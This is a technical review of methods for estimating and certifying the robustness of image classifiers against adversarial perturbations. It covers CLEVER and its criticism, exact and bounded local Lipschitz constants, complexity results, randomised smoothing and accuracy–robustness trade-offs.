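All four radii are valid because none exceeds the true minimum adversarial distortion of 0.8. The best choice is R = 0.5, just before the bend. A larger region includes the slope of −5, so the formula allows for the margin falling at that rate from x = 0, even though it first rises by 0.5 before falling to the decision surface at 0.8. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore search for the R that gives the largest radius.

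They could calculate an upper limit on L only for networks with one hidden layer, because the computation grows rapidly with depth. For deeper networks, they applied the idea during training by penalising differences between the gradients of the scores. On a 32-layer network for CIFAR-10, the perturbations found by their attack were two to three times larger with this penalty than with standard regularisation, but accuracy was slightly lower. The sizes of these perturbations are only upper bounds on the minimum distortion, so they don't guarantee that smaller perturbations would fail.

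### Estimating the steepest slope from samples

Weng and colleagues extended the theorem to ReLU networks, whose slopes change abruptly at some points. Any straight line crosses only finitely many of these points, so the argument can be applied to each segment between them and the results summed. They then estimated L by sampling instead of calculating it, which works for a network of any depth.

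The largest gradient norm found by sampling random points never exceeds the true maximum and usually falls short of it. Dividing the margin by too small a slope gives too large a radius, which is dangerous because it overstates the classifier's robustness.

To correct for the shortfall, Weng and colleagues turned to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. As *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) explains, its central theorem does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages. If the maximum of a large sample settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only one of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end:

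G(y) = exp( −((a − y)/b)^c ) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a.

Here b sets the spread, c sets the shape, and a is the endpoint, the largest value that can occur. The slopes of a Lipschitz function have a finite upper limit, so Weng and colleagues took the reverse Weibull as the right family and its endpoint as the estimate of L. The algorithm for one image and one target class is as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within distance R of the image and compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each.
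2. Keep only the largest norm, and repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood and read off its endpoint â.
4. Report the smaller of g(x)/â and R.

For an untargeted score, one repeats this for every rival class and takes the smallest result. Weng and colleagues set R = 5 throughout. On a single graphics card of the time, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier, and 8.9 seconds for the larger Inception-v3. At 500 batches, that is 24 to 74 minutes per image and target. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave about the same score as 500.

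In the running example with R = 1, a quarter of the interval has slope −5, so every batch includes points from that part. All 500 maxima equal 5 and the score is 0.2, the correct safe radius for that R. However, the statistical theory doesn't apply here, since identical maxima have no distribution to fit. Weng and colleagues proved that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values, at most seven for two inputs and three hidden units. Realistic networks have so many linear regions that the values may be practically continuous, so how well the distribution fits has to be tested empirically.

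The evidence for the fit is good but limited. A standard test did not reject the reverse Weibull for 93% to 100% of the estimates, depending on the network and target. However, the test used the same maxima as the fit, which makes rejection less likely, and it mainly checks the bulk of the distribution, while the score depends on the endpoint, which lies beyond the data. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025), which applies the theory to a different problem, reports that classical estimators often fail to return the negative shape parameter that a finite endpoint requires. CLEVER avoids this failure by fitting only the family that has a finite endpoint, so it returns an endpoint whether or not the data support one.

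The sampling region is another weakness. In a high-dimensional ball, almost all the volume lies near the surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, about 95% of uniformly drawn points fall in the outermost thousandth of the radius. At R = 5 in the l2 norm, CLEVER therefore measures slopes almost exactly 5 away from the image. Attacks changed the predictions of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at an average distance of about 0.2, so the sample could easily miss a steep region close to the image.

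### How the scores compare with attacks

Weng and colleagues tested eleven networks. For each image, they compared the CLEVER score with the distortion needed by an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method and by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen class. The table gives average l2 values for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The "least likely" target is the class the network gave the lowest probability, and the "runner-up" is the class it ranked second.

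| Network | Target class | Attack distortion | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | Least likely | 2.377 | 1.257 |
| MNIST, same with bounded ReLU | Least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Least likely | 0.836 | 0.156 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| Inception-v3 | Least likely | 0.628 | 0.524 |
| ResNet-50 | Least likely | 0.767 | 0.357 |
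| MobileNet | Least likely | 0.837 | 0.617 |

In most cases the score was below the attack's distortion and of a similar size, as a good lower bound would be. It also improved greatly on an earlier estimator, which used the slopes between pairs of sampled points. Each of those slopes is an average over the line between two points, so it misses the steepest parts. On the ordinary MNIST network, the earlier estimator gave 9.947, although the attack succeeded with a distortion of only 2.377.

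A lower bound that exceeds the size of a known adversarial example is wrong for that input. On Inception-v3, the CLEVER score did so for 25% of images when the target was the least likely class, 23% when it was a random class and 15% when it was the runner-up. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, it did so for at most 4%. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was usually small. These percentages, which come from a single attack, may undercount the errors, because a score below the attack's distortion may still exceed the true minimum.

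In two rows of the table, even the average score is above the average distortion, which means that many individual scores must be wrong, some by a wide margin. The result for bounded ReLU, a defence that caps the output of each unit, is the more serious because it affects the comparison between networks. The defence raised the average score from 1.257 to 3.312, while the distortion that the attack needed fell slightly. Anyone comparing the scores would conclude that the defence had made the network more than twice as robust. A unit at its cap passes on no gradient, so the defence may have created flat areas that caused the sample to miss the steep ones. This was also the only network whose score still changed noticeably as Weng and colleagues added batches.

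In the l-infinity norm, no score for the three ImageNet networks exceeded an attack's distortion, but the scores were much looser. For Inception-v3 with a random target, the average score was 0.002, and the smaller of the two attacks' average distortions was 0.012.

### Goodfellow's staircase

The best-known criticism came from Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to introduce the fast gradient sign method. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a classifier on which the score must fail. Take any vulnerable network and round its input first, using the staircase function

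h(x) = ceil(cx)/c,

where ceil rounds up to the next whole number and c is the number of steps per unit. With c = 255, ordinary image files pass through unchanged, because their pixels already take only 256 values. The network makes the same predictions on them and is as vulnerable as before. But the staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so a randomly drawn point has a gradient of zero.

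The theorem does not cover functions with jumps, because they have no Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The resulting function satisfies the theorem's assumptions, but narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling a non-zero gradient arbitrarily small.

The running example shows the size of the error. Put such a staircase in front of it, with 255 steps per unit and ramps that fill 5 parts in 100 million of the range. The prediction still changes at about 0.8. The ramps have to make up the whole rise of the staircase, so they are 20 million times as steep as the original function, and the steepest slope is about 100 million. The theorem remains correct and gives a safe radius of about 0.00000001, which is valid but useless. CLEVER with R = 1 draws 512,000 points, and the chance that even one lands on a ramp is

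1 − (1 − 0.00000005)^512,000 ≈ 2.5%.

In the other 97.5% of runs, every sampled slope is zero. Dividing the margin by a zero slope gives no finite bound, so the score equals its cap of 1, although the true distance is 0.8. Weng and colleagues recommend increasing the number of batches until the score settles, but here it would settle immediately on the wrong value. Doubling the sample would raise the chance of landing on a ramp only to about 5%. With more inputs, each point would have more chances to land on a ramp, but narrower ramps would offset this. The same limit applies to any claim about a whole region based on random samples, including claims about explanations.

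This is an example of gradient masking. The gradients of a masked network may be too small, point in the wrong direction or be too noisy to follow, so attacks that rely on them make the network look safer than it is. Goodfellow mainly argues that CLEVER also overestimates the safety of masked networks for the same reason, and that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Agreement between a CLEVER score and a gradient-based attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, because gradient masking can distort both results.

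Goodfellow also raised the practical problem that computers store numbers with limited precision. Any non-constant function they compute therefore changes in tiny jumps and, strictly speaking, is not Lipschitz. For example, a sigmoid unit's output levels off at both ends, where its slope can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The CLEVER score doesn't show when this has happened, so a high score could mean either that the network is robust or that the estimate has failed.

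### The reply from CLEVER's inventors

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that these concerns "can be safely eliminated". Their arguments answer some of the objections well, but not the central one.

CLEVER computes gradients from the raw scores, not the softmax probabilities. This prevents one common failure, since the softmax flattens out when a network is very confident. It doesn't help with sigmoid units inside the network, which can level off before the raw scores are computed. Limited numerical precision is a less serious objection, because software for computing gradients applies the rules of calculus to the intended function, so tiny rounding jumps in the output don't normally affect the result.

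Weng and colleagues also argue that CLEVER samples so many points that some are likely to fall outside any area with masked gradients. This is reasonable if the masking affects only a small area around the image, but it fails for the staircase, which is flat almost everywhere.

To handle the staircase, Weng and colleagues adopt Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The network processes the rounded input as usual, but the gradient calculation treats the rounding step as if it returned its input unchanged, which recovers the slopes of the underlying network. They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a 121-layer DenseNet classifier and two transformations that mask gradients: reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 and compressing the image as a JPEG.

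| Transformation | Runner-up | Random target | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Reduction to 3 bits | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The scores fell by 19% to 28%, so neither transformation produced the false improvement that Goodfellow had predicted for the original method. This repairs the method for evaluators who know that the transformation is present.

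The repaired score is still not a lower bound for the complete classifier, because it uses the slopes of the network alone, while an attacker's input passes through the transformation first. Suppose the rounding in the running example is very coarse, with c = 1. The input 0 stays at 0, but any input just above 0 becomes 1, where the margin is −1, so an arbitrarily small change alters the prediction. With BPDA, the largest slope sampled at 0 and 1 is 5, which gives a score of 0.2. The discrepancy is much smaller with fine rounding, because the transformation moves each input number by less than one step.

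Finally, Weng and colleagues describe CLEVER as a tool for designers, who know how their own network processes its input. Goodfellow had already conceded that a user who knows the cause of the gradient masking might get reasonable estimates by removing it. This leaves open the case where the estimate is wrong and the user does not know it.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* also introduces a second-order score, which takes account of curvature. If b is the length of the gradient at x and a is the largest curvature within distance R, then

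g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − b‖δ‖ − ½a‖δ‖²,

and the safe radius is the size of δ at which the right-hand side reaches zero, again capped at R:

min( (−b + √(b² + 2a·g(x)))/a, R ).

Only the curvature a needs sampling, since b is known exactly. On a CIFAR-10 network with smooth activation functions, the second-order score was higher than the original for 82% of the images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when the target was random. The method requires a function with a second derivative everywhere, which rules out ReLU networks. In the running example, the sampled curvature would be zero because the margin is straight on both sides of the bend. As a approaches zero, the formula approaches g(x)/b = 1, which again exceeds the true distance of 0.8.

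### Gradient masking that nobody intended

Gradient masking that a network acquires in training is harder to notice than masking caused by a rounding step or a JPEG filter, which a designer can usually identify. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) found several examples of learned masking among CIFAR-10 defences. One network, trained on examples from the fast gradient sign method with a limit of 16/255, classified 71% of unaltered images correctly but 88.5% of images altered by that same attack, which is suspicious in itself. Its accuracy against PGD was 0%. Two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, kept 73.5% and 67.5% accuracy against PGD at 8/255, but only 39% each against AutoAttack.

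Gomes treats masking as a matter of degree and lists signs of it. Attacks without access to the gradients may do better than attacks that use them. Accuracy may not fall when the attacker has a larger budget, or may stay above zero when the budget is unlimited. Gomes also lists a large gap between a one-step attack and stronger ones as a sign. Anyone using a CLEVER score can run the same checks, which the score alone cannot replace.

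Gomes found that the loss in these networks rose sharply and then fell rapidly along the gradient away from an image. Their gradients are therefore large but misleading, whereas those of the staircase are zero. CLEVER uses only the size of the gradient, not its direction, so if its samples include these steep areas the score should fall, which would be the correct result. Gomes did not test CLEVER, but the comparison suggests that the score is most at risk from flat masking. The size of the sampling region also matters, because the steep areas were close to the images and points at a distance of 5 might miss them.

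### How researchers use and rate CLEVER now

CLEVER spread partly because it was easy to obtain. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) included the targeted and untargeted versions in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, a widely compatible software library that also contains many attacks and defences. Their documentation describes the score as an estimate of a lower bound.

*Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) calls CLEVER "a reliable and well-established measure of local adversarial robustness", but its account of the score does not mention gradient masking. The paper takes from CLEVER the idea that the shape of the classifier around an unaltered input can indicate in advance how hard an attack will be, and does not use the score to measure robustness. This is a more modest use, since an attack can later test the prediction.

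Studies also use the name CLEVER for quite different calculations. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) compares a new measure with CLEVER, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. It sets R to 0.1, so no score can exceed 0.1, and samples 100 points per input, compared with 512,000 in the original experiments. A sample of 100 points has a 37% chance of missing a steep region that fills 1% of the sampled volume. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes its CLEVER score for a class of network traffic as an average distance, and takes a low value to mean that the class's samples cluster tightly. The original score does not measure clustering. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the radius, the number of samples and the formula all match.

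In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of methods for estimating Lipschitz constants, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) rate CLEVER as scalable and often close to the true local value, but note that it provides no formal certificate. This fits the experiments of Weng and colleagues, in which most scores were plausible but a substantial minority were demonstrably too high. A CLEVER score can help to compare similar networks when separate tests have found no sign of gradient masking, but it cannot establish a safe radius. That requires methods that bound the steepest slope with certainty, which take much more computation.

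## Exact and guaranteed local Lipschitz constants

An overestimate of the steepest slope gives a safe radius that is smaller than necessary but still valid. An underestimate, which CLEVER can produce, gives a radius that is not guaranteed to be safe. Methods with a guarantee therefore compute either the exact local Lipschitz constant or an upper bound on it.

The radius they yield is a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion, so the nearest adversarial example may be much farther away.

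### Multiplying the layer norms

Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced adversarial examples, also gave the simplest guaranteed bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. Multiplying by a matrix W scales the distance between two inputs by at most ‖W‖, the largest singular value of W, and a ReLU never increases that distance. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is therefore at most the product of the norms of its layers' weight matrices. They called this product a conservative measure of the network's instability.

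The product of the layers' norms takes almost no time to compute and is a valid bound for every input, but it can grow exponentially with depth, as *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out. For example, ten layers with a norm of 2 each give a product of 1,024.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, explain why the true constant is usually much smaller than the product. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out of the ReLU as the direction the next layer stretches most, and in practice these directions rarely line up. They calculate that in an ideal case, where the directions are random and each layer stretches one direction far more than the others, the product is too high by a factor of about π per activation layer, or about 100 for a network with five linear layers.

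They also trained small networks with only two inputs, for which a fine grid search comes close to the true constant. With four layers, the product was 33 and the grid search found 6.6. With ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the grid search found 17.1. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the product was 36 million, so an image with a margin of 10 would get a safe radius of less than a millionth. A refinement called SeqLip, which searches over the on-off patterns between each pair of neighbouring layers, reduced the 36 million to 5.5 million. The search is only approximate on networks of that size, so the lower figure is not a guaranteed upper bound.

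The gap can be even wider. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports an upper bound of 9.67 × 10¹² for GoogleNet, another ImageNet classifier, while the steepest slope between any two sampled inputs was 0.048. The true constant lies between these numbers, which differ by a factor of 200 trillion.

One remedy is to bound each layer only over the inputs that can reach it from the region of interest. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) does this for a layer and its ReLU together. The bound is small for small regions and approaches the ordinary layer norm as the region grows. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) combines such bounds across whole networks and tracks which units must output zero. The method ran on AlexNet and VGG-16 and gave the highest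 guaranteed minimum distortions then known for networks of that size.

### An example with two neurons

For x ≥ −1, two hidden neurons are enough to write the running example without its direct connection from input to output:

g(x) = max(0, x + 1) − 6 max(0, x − 0.5).

This version is zero for x below −1, which does not affect the minimum distortion of 0.8 at x = 0. Its slope is a₁ − 6a₂, where a₁ is 1 when the first neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and a₂ is defined the same way for the second neuron.

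The first layer has weights 1 and 1, so its norm is √2, and the second has weights 1 and −6, so its norm is √37. The product of the norms is √74 ≈ 8.60, but the steepest slope has magnitude 5. A slope of −6 would require the second neuron to be on while the first is off, which cannot happen because the second switches on at 0.5 and the first is on everywhere above −1. The tightness of a bound depends largely on whether the method can rule out such impossible activation patterns.

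### Searching the on-off patterns

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, introduced LipMIP, a method that rules out every impossible pattern. It turns the search for the steepest slope into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It has four steps:

1. Find a range [l, u] for the input z of each neuron over the whole region.
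2. Give each neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and tie it to the sign of z. One way to do this is the constraint l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ ua, which forces z to be at least zero when a = 1 and at most zero when a = 0.
3. Write out the calculation of the gradient, which runs backwards from the output, using the same variables. A neuron passes on the slope t that it receives from later layers if it is on, and passes on zero if it is off. The result y = at is a product of two unknowns, but if t lies between l′ and u′, four linear constraints express it exactly: l′a ≤ y ≤ u′a and t − u′(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ t − l′(1 − a).
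4. Have a standard solver find the largest possible norm of the gradient.

The solver can stop early and still return a guaranteed upper bound. The basic version handles the l1 and l-infinity norms, because linear constraints can express both.

Take the region from −1.2 to 1.2 in the two-neuron example. The input of the first neuron ranges from −0.2 to 2.2 and that of the second from −1.7 to 0.7, so both neurons can switch. The constraints are

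−0.2(1 − a₁) ≤ x + 1 ≤ 2.2a₁ and −1.7(1 − a₂) ≤ x − 0.5 ≤ 0.7a₂.

Setting a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1 would require x to be at most −1 and at least 0.5, so the solver discards this pattern. The other three patterns have slopes of 0, 1 and −5, so the exact constant is 5.

A faster version, LipLP, lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve, but it allows neurons to be partly on. The worst case is then x = 0.5 with a₂ = 1 and a₁ = 0.68, which gives a bound of 5.32.

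Exactness also requires care at the points where a ReLU network bends, because software can return the wrong slope there. The function 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at x = 0, because it sets the slope of each ReLU to zero at its bend. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors can occur only in networks whose bends coincide in special ways, and almost no choice of weights produces such a network.

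### Passing ranges through the Jacobian

FastLip, a method from the team behind CLEVER, avoids the search. Jordan and Dimakis show that one can derive it by passing ranges forwards and then backwards through the network. A layer with weights W and offsets b turns a range with centre c and half-width r into one with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The forward ranges show which neurons must be on, which must be off and which could be either. On the way back, a slope range stays the same at a neuron that is on, becomes zero at one that is off and widens to include zero at one that could be either. This gives a range for every entry of the gradient, and the largest norm within those ranges is the bound.

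This procedure treats undecided neurons as if they switched independently. In the two-neuron example, on the region from −1.2 to 1.2, it therefore allows the impossible slope of −6. On smaller regions, fewer neurons are undecided and the bound becomes exact:

| Region around 0 | Layer norms | Ranges | LipLP | LipMIP (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 8.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ±1 | 8.60 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
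| ±1.2 | 8.60 | 6 | 5.32 | 5 |

For the largest region, the corresponding safe radii are 0.12, 0.17, 0.19 and 0.20. All are valid but far below the true distance of 0.8.

The differences are larger on trained networks. Jordan and Dimakis compared the methods over l-infinity balls of radius 0.1 on networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each, trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. They repeated the test over the whole unit cube on similarly small networks with ten inputs, trained on synthetic data. The errors below are relative to the exact constant.

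| Method | Time, digits | Error, digits | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled slope | 0.33 s | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | 20.6 s | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | 69.2 s | 0 | 0 |
| LipLP | 0.23 s | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | 20.6 s | +114% | +39% |
| Layer norms | under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |

CLEVER underestimates the slope on the digits by 37%, which is dangerous because it makes the safe radius 59% too large. FastLip is thousands of times faster than LipMIP. Its bound is close enough to be useful on the small region but not on the large one, where many more neurons can switch. LipSDP bounds the slope over all inputs and in the l2 norm, so this comparison puts it at a disadvantage.

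LipMIP's running time had a standard deviation as large as its mean, and Jordan and Dimakis did not expect the method to work on large image classifiers. They see its main use as a reference for checking faster methods. On a synthetic dataset, the other methods' estimates became less accurate as training went on. The exact constant rose during training, and it rose more with a penalty on large weights, a common way to keep a network smooth, than with no penalty.

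### Certifying deeper networks layer by layer

For the l2 norm, the tightest scalable bounds come from semidefinite programs, in which the unknowns form a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. LipSDP (2019) uses the fact that a ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, so a neuron's output changes by between zero and the change in its input. It combines these constraints for all the neurons, each with its own adjustable weight, into one matrix condition and finds the smallest Lipschitz bound for which the condition holds. The computation required rises steeply as layers are added.

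Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, split this condition into a series of small problems, one per layer, so that computation time grows only in proportion to depth. Each step passes on a matrix that summarises the layers before it. The method also uses the region around the input to narrow the limits on the activation slopes. At each layer, it multiplies the region's radius by a guaranteed Lipschitz constant, already computed, from the input to each neuron. This bounds how far the neuron's input can move from its value at the centre. If the resulting range excludes zero, the slope of a ReLU is fixed at 0 or 1. The narrower slope limits tighten the bound for the next layer.

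The most accurate of the three versions adjusts one weight per neuron, a faster one adjusts one per layer, and the fastest replaces the optimisation with a formula and finishes almost instantly.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested versions of their method on random networks with 5 inputs, 30 to 70 layers and 60 to 120 neurons per layer, with a 60-minute time limit. Ordinary LipSDP exceeded the limit, so they compared their method with a version of LipSDP that splits the network into blocks of ten layers and multiplies the blocks' bounds. For 60 layers of 120 neurons, the most accurate version of their method gave a bound more than a billion times lower than split LipSDP did. Such extreme ratios occur where the network is nearly flat around the input, because a bound over all inputs cannot reflect that local flatness.

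A more informative test used progressively smaller regions. For a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product of the layer norms was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The gradient at the centre had a norm of 0.0015, so no valid bound could be lower than that. The bound from the most accurate version dropped sharply once the radius reached 1/25 and came close to 0.0015 for the smallest regions, where it is practically exact.

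The evidence from trained classifiers is more modest. Xu and Sivaranjani certified an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained with a Jacobian penalty. Their bound L limits how fast the whole vector of class scores can change within a region. The difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast, so the safe radius is the smaller of margin/(√2L) and the radius of the region. On average, this safe radius was 6.14 times as large as the one computed from the product of the layer norms. That product was 236, which gives a radius of 0.03 for a margin of 10. They leave convolutional and residual networks, which include most image classifiers, to future work.

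### How hard the problem is

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact l2 Lipschitz constant over all inputs is NP-hard, even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so no polynomial-time algorithm can always compute it unless P = NP. In their construction, choosing which neurons are on is equivalent to maximising a quadratic function of variables between 0 and 1, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

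Jordan and Dimakis proved that even a rough approximation of the Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. For ReLU networks with d inputs, under the l1 and l-infinity norms, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about d^(1−c) of the true constant, for any c > 0. When c is small, this factor grows almost linearly with d.

The proof starts from the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two connected. The ReLU network has one input and one neuron for each vertex. A vertex's neuron switches on only when its own input is close to 1 and the inputs of all connected vertices are close to −1, so two connected vertices never have their neurons on together. The output weights make each active neuron add exactly 1 to the l1 norm of the gradient, so the steepest slope equals the size of the largest unconnected set. The slope is steepest only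 where every input is between −1 and 1, so restricting the region to that box does not make the problem easier.

As published, the theorem assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the statement that no algorithm can solve the logic problem 3-SAT in sub-exponential time. Luo and colleagues repeated this assumption in their July 2026 review.

The hardness of approximating the Lipschitz constant requires only that P ≠ NP, which is unproven but a weaker assumption than the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Jordan and Dimakis use the hypothesis only to establish that the largest unconnected set is hard to approximate. For that step, they cite Zuckerman's *Linear Degree Extractors and the Inapproximability of Max Clique and Chromatic Number* (2007), which proves that approximating the largest fully connected set within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard, where n is the number of points. Swapping connected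 and unconnected pairs turns one problem into the other. The result of Scaman and Virmaux also requires only that P ≠ NP.

These results describe the worst case over all possible networks. They rule out a fast method that is always accurate, but a fast method can still be accurate on the networks that people train, particularly in regions so small that few neurons can switch on or off.

### Verifying the margin directly

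Even an exact Lipschitz constant can give a needlessly small safe radius. In the running example, the best choice of region gives only 0.5. Checking directly whether the margin stays positive for every perturbation up to size r avoids this loss.

A mixed-integer program can answer this exactly for a ReLU network. It uses the same on-off variables as LipMIP but needs only the forward calculation. In the running example, for r between 0.5 and 1, the lowest margin is 1 − r (at the left end) when the second neuron is off and 4 − 5r (at the right end) when it is on. Both are positive exactly when r is below 0.8, so the program recovers the minimum adversarial distortion of 0.8.

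Methods that need less computation again pass ranges through the network. For r above 0.5, the first neuron contributes at least 1 − r to the margin, and the second subtracts at most 6(r − 0.5). The margin is therefore at least 4 − 7r, which is positive up to r = 0.57. Although this calculation combines the left end of the interval for one neuron with the right end for the other, it still certifies a larger radius than the exact Lipschitz constant does.

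Jordan and Dimakis point out that Lipschitz bounds have the advantage of covering every input in a region with a single bound, whereas margin verification must be repeated for each input. In the running example, the constant of 5 on the interval from −1 to 1 also gives a safe radius at x = 0.3. The margin there is 1.3, so the radius is 0.26, compared with a true distance of 0.5.

### Randomised smoothing

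Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it uses only their predictions. It replaces the classifier with an averaged version. To classify x, one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common class. If the network returns class A with probability p > ½ under this noise, the smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change within the l2 distance

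r = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. Of all classifiers with the same p, the one most vulnerable to a shift in a given direction has a flat boundary at right angles to it. After a shift of length r, its probability of returning A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half at exactly the distance above.

The averaging limits the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) to 1/σ, however steep the original network is. Goodfellow's staircase would not break this guarantee, because the method doesn't use gradients.

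The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, whose predictions can differ from those of the original. In the running example, the original returns class A between −1 and 0.8. At x = 0, smoothing has these effects:

| σ | Probability of A at x = 0 | Certified radius | Distance to the smoothed boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.922 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.629 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
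| 2 | 0.347 | none | none |

At σ = 2, so much of the noise lands outside the interval that the smoothed classifier assigns every input to class B, which makes it robust to any perturbation but useless for classification.

In practice p is unknown, so one estimates a lower limit from samples. If the classifier assigns all 1,000 noisy copies to class A, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. At σ = 0.25 this certifies a radius of 0.62 instead of 0.80. The guarantee therefore has a small, known chance of error. CLEVER also relies on samples, but its chance of error has no known limit.

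The noise is also much larger than the perturbations it protects against. For an MNIST image with 784 inputs, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 7, about ten times the radius it can certify with 1,000 samples. The network must classify such noisy images correctly, so it usually needs training on them. Each prediction also takes many runs of the network, and deploying the original network instead would save time but lose the guarantee.

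## Do locally smoother classifiers resist attack? The accuracy and robustness study of 2020

A guaranteed local Lipschitz constant can prove that one input is safe up to some distance, but it doesn't show whether smoother networks are harder to attack in practice or how much smoothness reduces accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy). Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) studied both questions on four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They concluded that a classifier can in principle be smooth, robust and accurate at once, and attributed the loss of accuracy seen in practice to current training methods.

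### How far apart the classes are

If two images of different classes are less than 2ε apart, an attacker who can change each by up to ε can move both to the same point, and no classifier can label that point correctly for both. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label, using pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual attack size ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance divided by ε |
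|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

Every ratio is above 2, so no such conflict arises in these datasets. The figures exclude a few images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels.

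This test is easy to pass, however. When Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random as a control, the smallest distance between training images with different labels was 0.231 on MNIST and 0.125 on CIFAR-10, still more than 2ε in both cases. The l-infinity norm measures only the largest difference in any pixel, and two different images nearly always differ strongly in at least one.

### From separation to a robust classifier

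Suppose that any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues give class i the score

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and predict the class with the lowest score. Moving x by some amount changes its distance to any class by at most that amount, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. An image of class y has a score of 0 for y and at least 2 for every other class. After a move of less than r, the score for y is still below 1 and the others are still above 1, so the prediction is the same.

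The margin is at least 2, and the slope of the difference between any two scores is at most 2/r. Dividing the margin by this slope gives the same safe radius of r. The proof depends on both the smoothness and the margin.

This classifier has to store every example. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, called this unrealistic and also doubted that uncurated real-world classes are so well separated. Yang and colleagues meant the construction only as a proof of existence. To show that ordinary networks can represent such a function, they trained networks with access to the test images. Accuracy under attack was at least 99.9% on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. The architectures are evidently flexible enough, but the experiment does not show that a network can learn such a function without seeing the test images.

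### Smoothness in trained networks

For networks trained in the normal way, Yang and colleagues measured smoothness with an "empirical Lipschitz constant". It is the average over n test images of

max over x′ within ε of x of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖_∞.

The numerator adds up the changes in all the scores, and a ten-step search similar to PGD looks for the x′ that maximises the ratio.

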